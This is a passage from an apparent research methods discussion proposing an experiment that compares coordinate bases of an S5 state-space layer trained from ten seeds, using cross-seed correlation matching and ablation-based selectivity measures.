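A researcher could compare the candidate axes directly by training one layer from ten random starting points. Suppose a layer like S5 receives four independent signals and has to output a fading average of each, two over 20 steps, one over 100 and one over 500. The researcher keeps the rest of the network fixed so that all ten versions of the layer have comparable inputs and outputs. The researcher would first check that the versions learned nearly the same kernel, because otherwise differences between their states may have nothing to do with the choice of axes.

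The researcher then expresses each layer in every form and runs all versions on the same new sequences. For each pair of seeds, the researcher correlates every coordinate of one layer with every coordinate of the other and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute correlation. The score should be the margin by which each coordinate's correlation with its partner exceeds its correlation with the next best candidate, because some forms have coordinates that resemble each other. Modes driven by the same input, for instance, can be strongly correlated, so even a wrong pairing would have a high total correlation.

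| Axes | Freedom to allow for in the pairing | Main source of misleading matches |
|---|---|---|
| Companion, with a fixed selection of columns | none | coordinates that are delayed copies of one signal |
| Modal | order, scale, and sign or phase | modes with similar poles |
| Balanced | signs, and rotations where singular values are equal | changes of rank between close singular values |
| Learned | order and scale | a large number of candidates |
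| Random rotation of the balanced axes | order and signs | none, since this is the baseline |

To measure selectivity, the researcher replaces one coordinate with its average value and records how much the error of each of the four outputs rises. The coordinate is not selective if the most affected output accounts for 25% of the total rise, and it affects only that output if the share is 100%. Random directions with the same total effect are again the control.

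The earlier argument about memory requirements predicts that the signals averaged over 100 and 500 steps will each have their own modes in every run, while the two signals averaged over 20 steps will share modes in mixtures that differ between seeds. If modal axes separated even the two 20-step signals, something in training, perhaps the Adam optimizer, would have to favour the stored axes. If modal axes matched across seeds no better than random rotations even for the two slower signals, the case for reading single modes would be weak. Learned axes might be the most selective and still match poorly across seeds, as Young's atoms did. They would then be useful for editing one particular model, but a label found in one training run would not apply to another.
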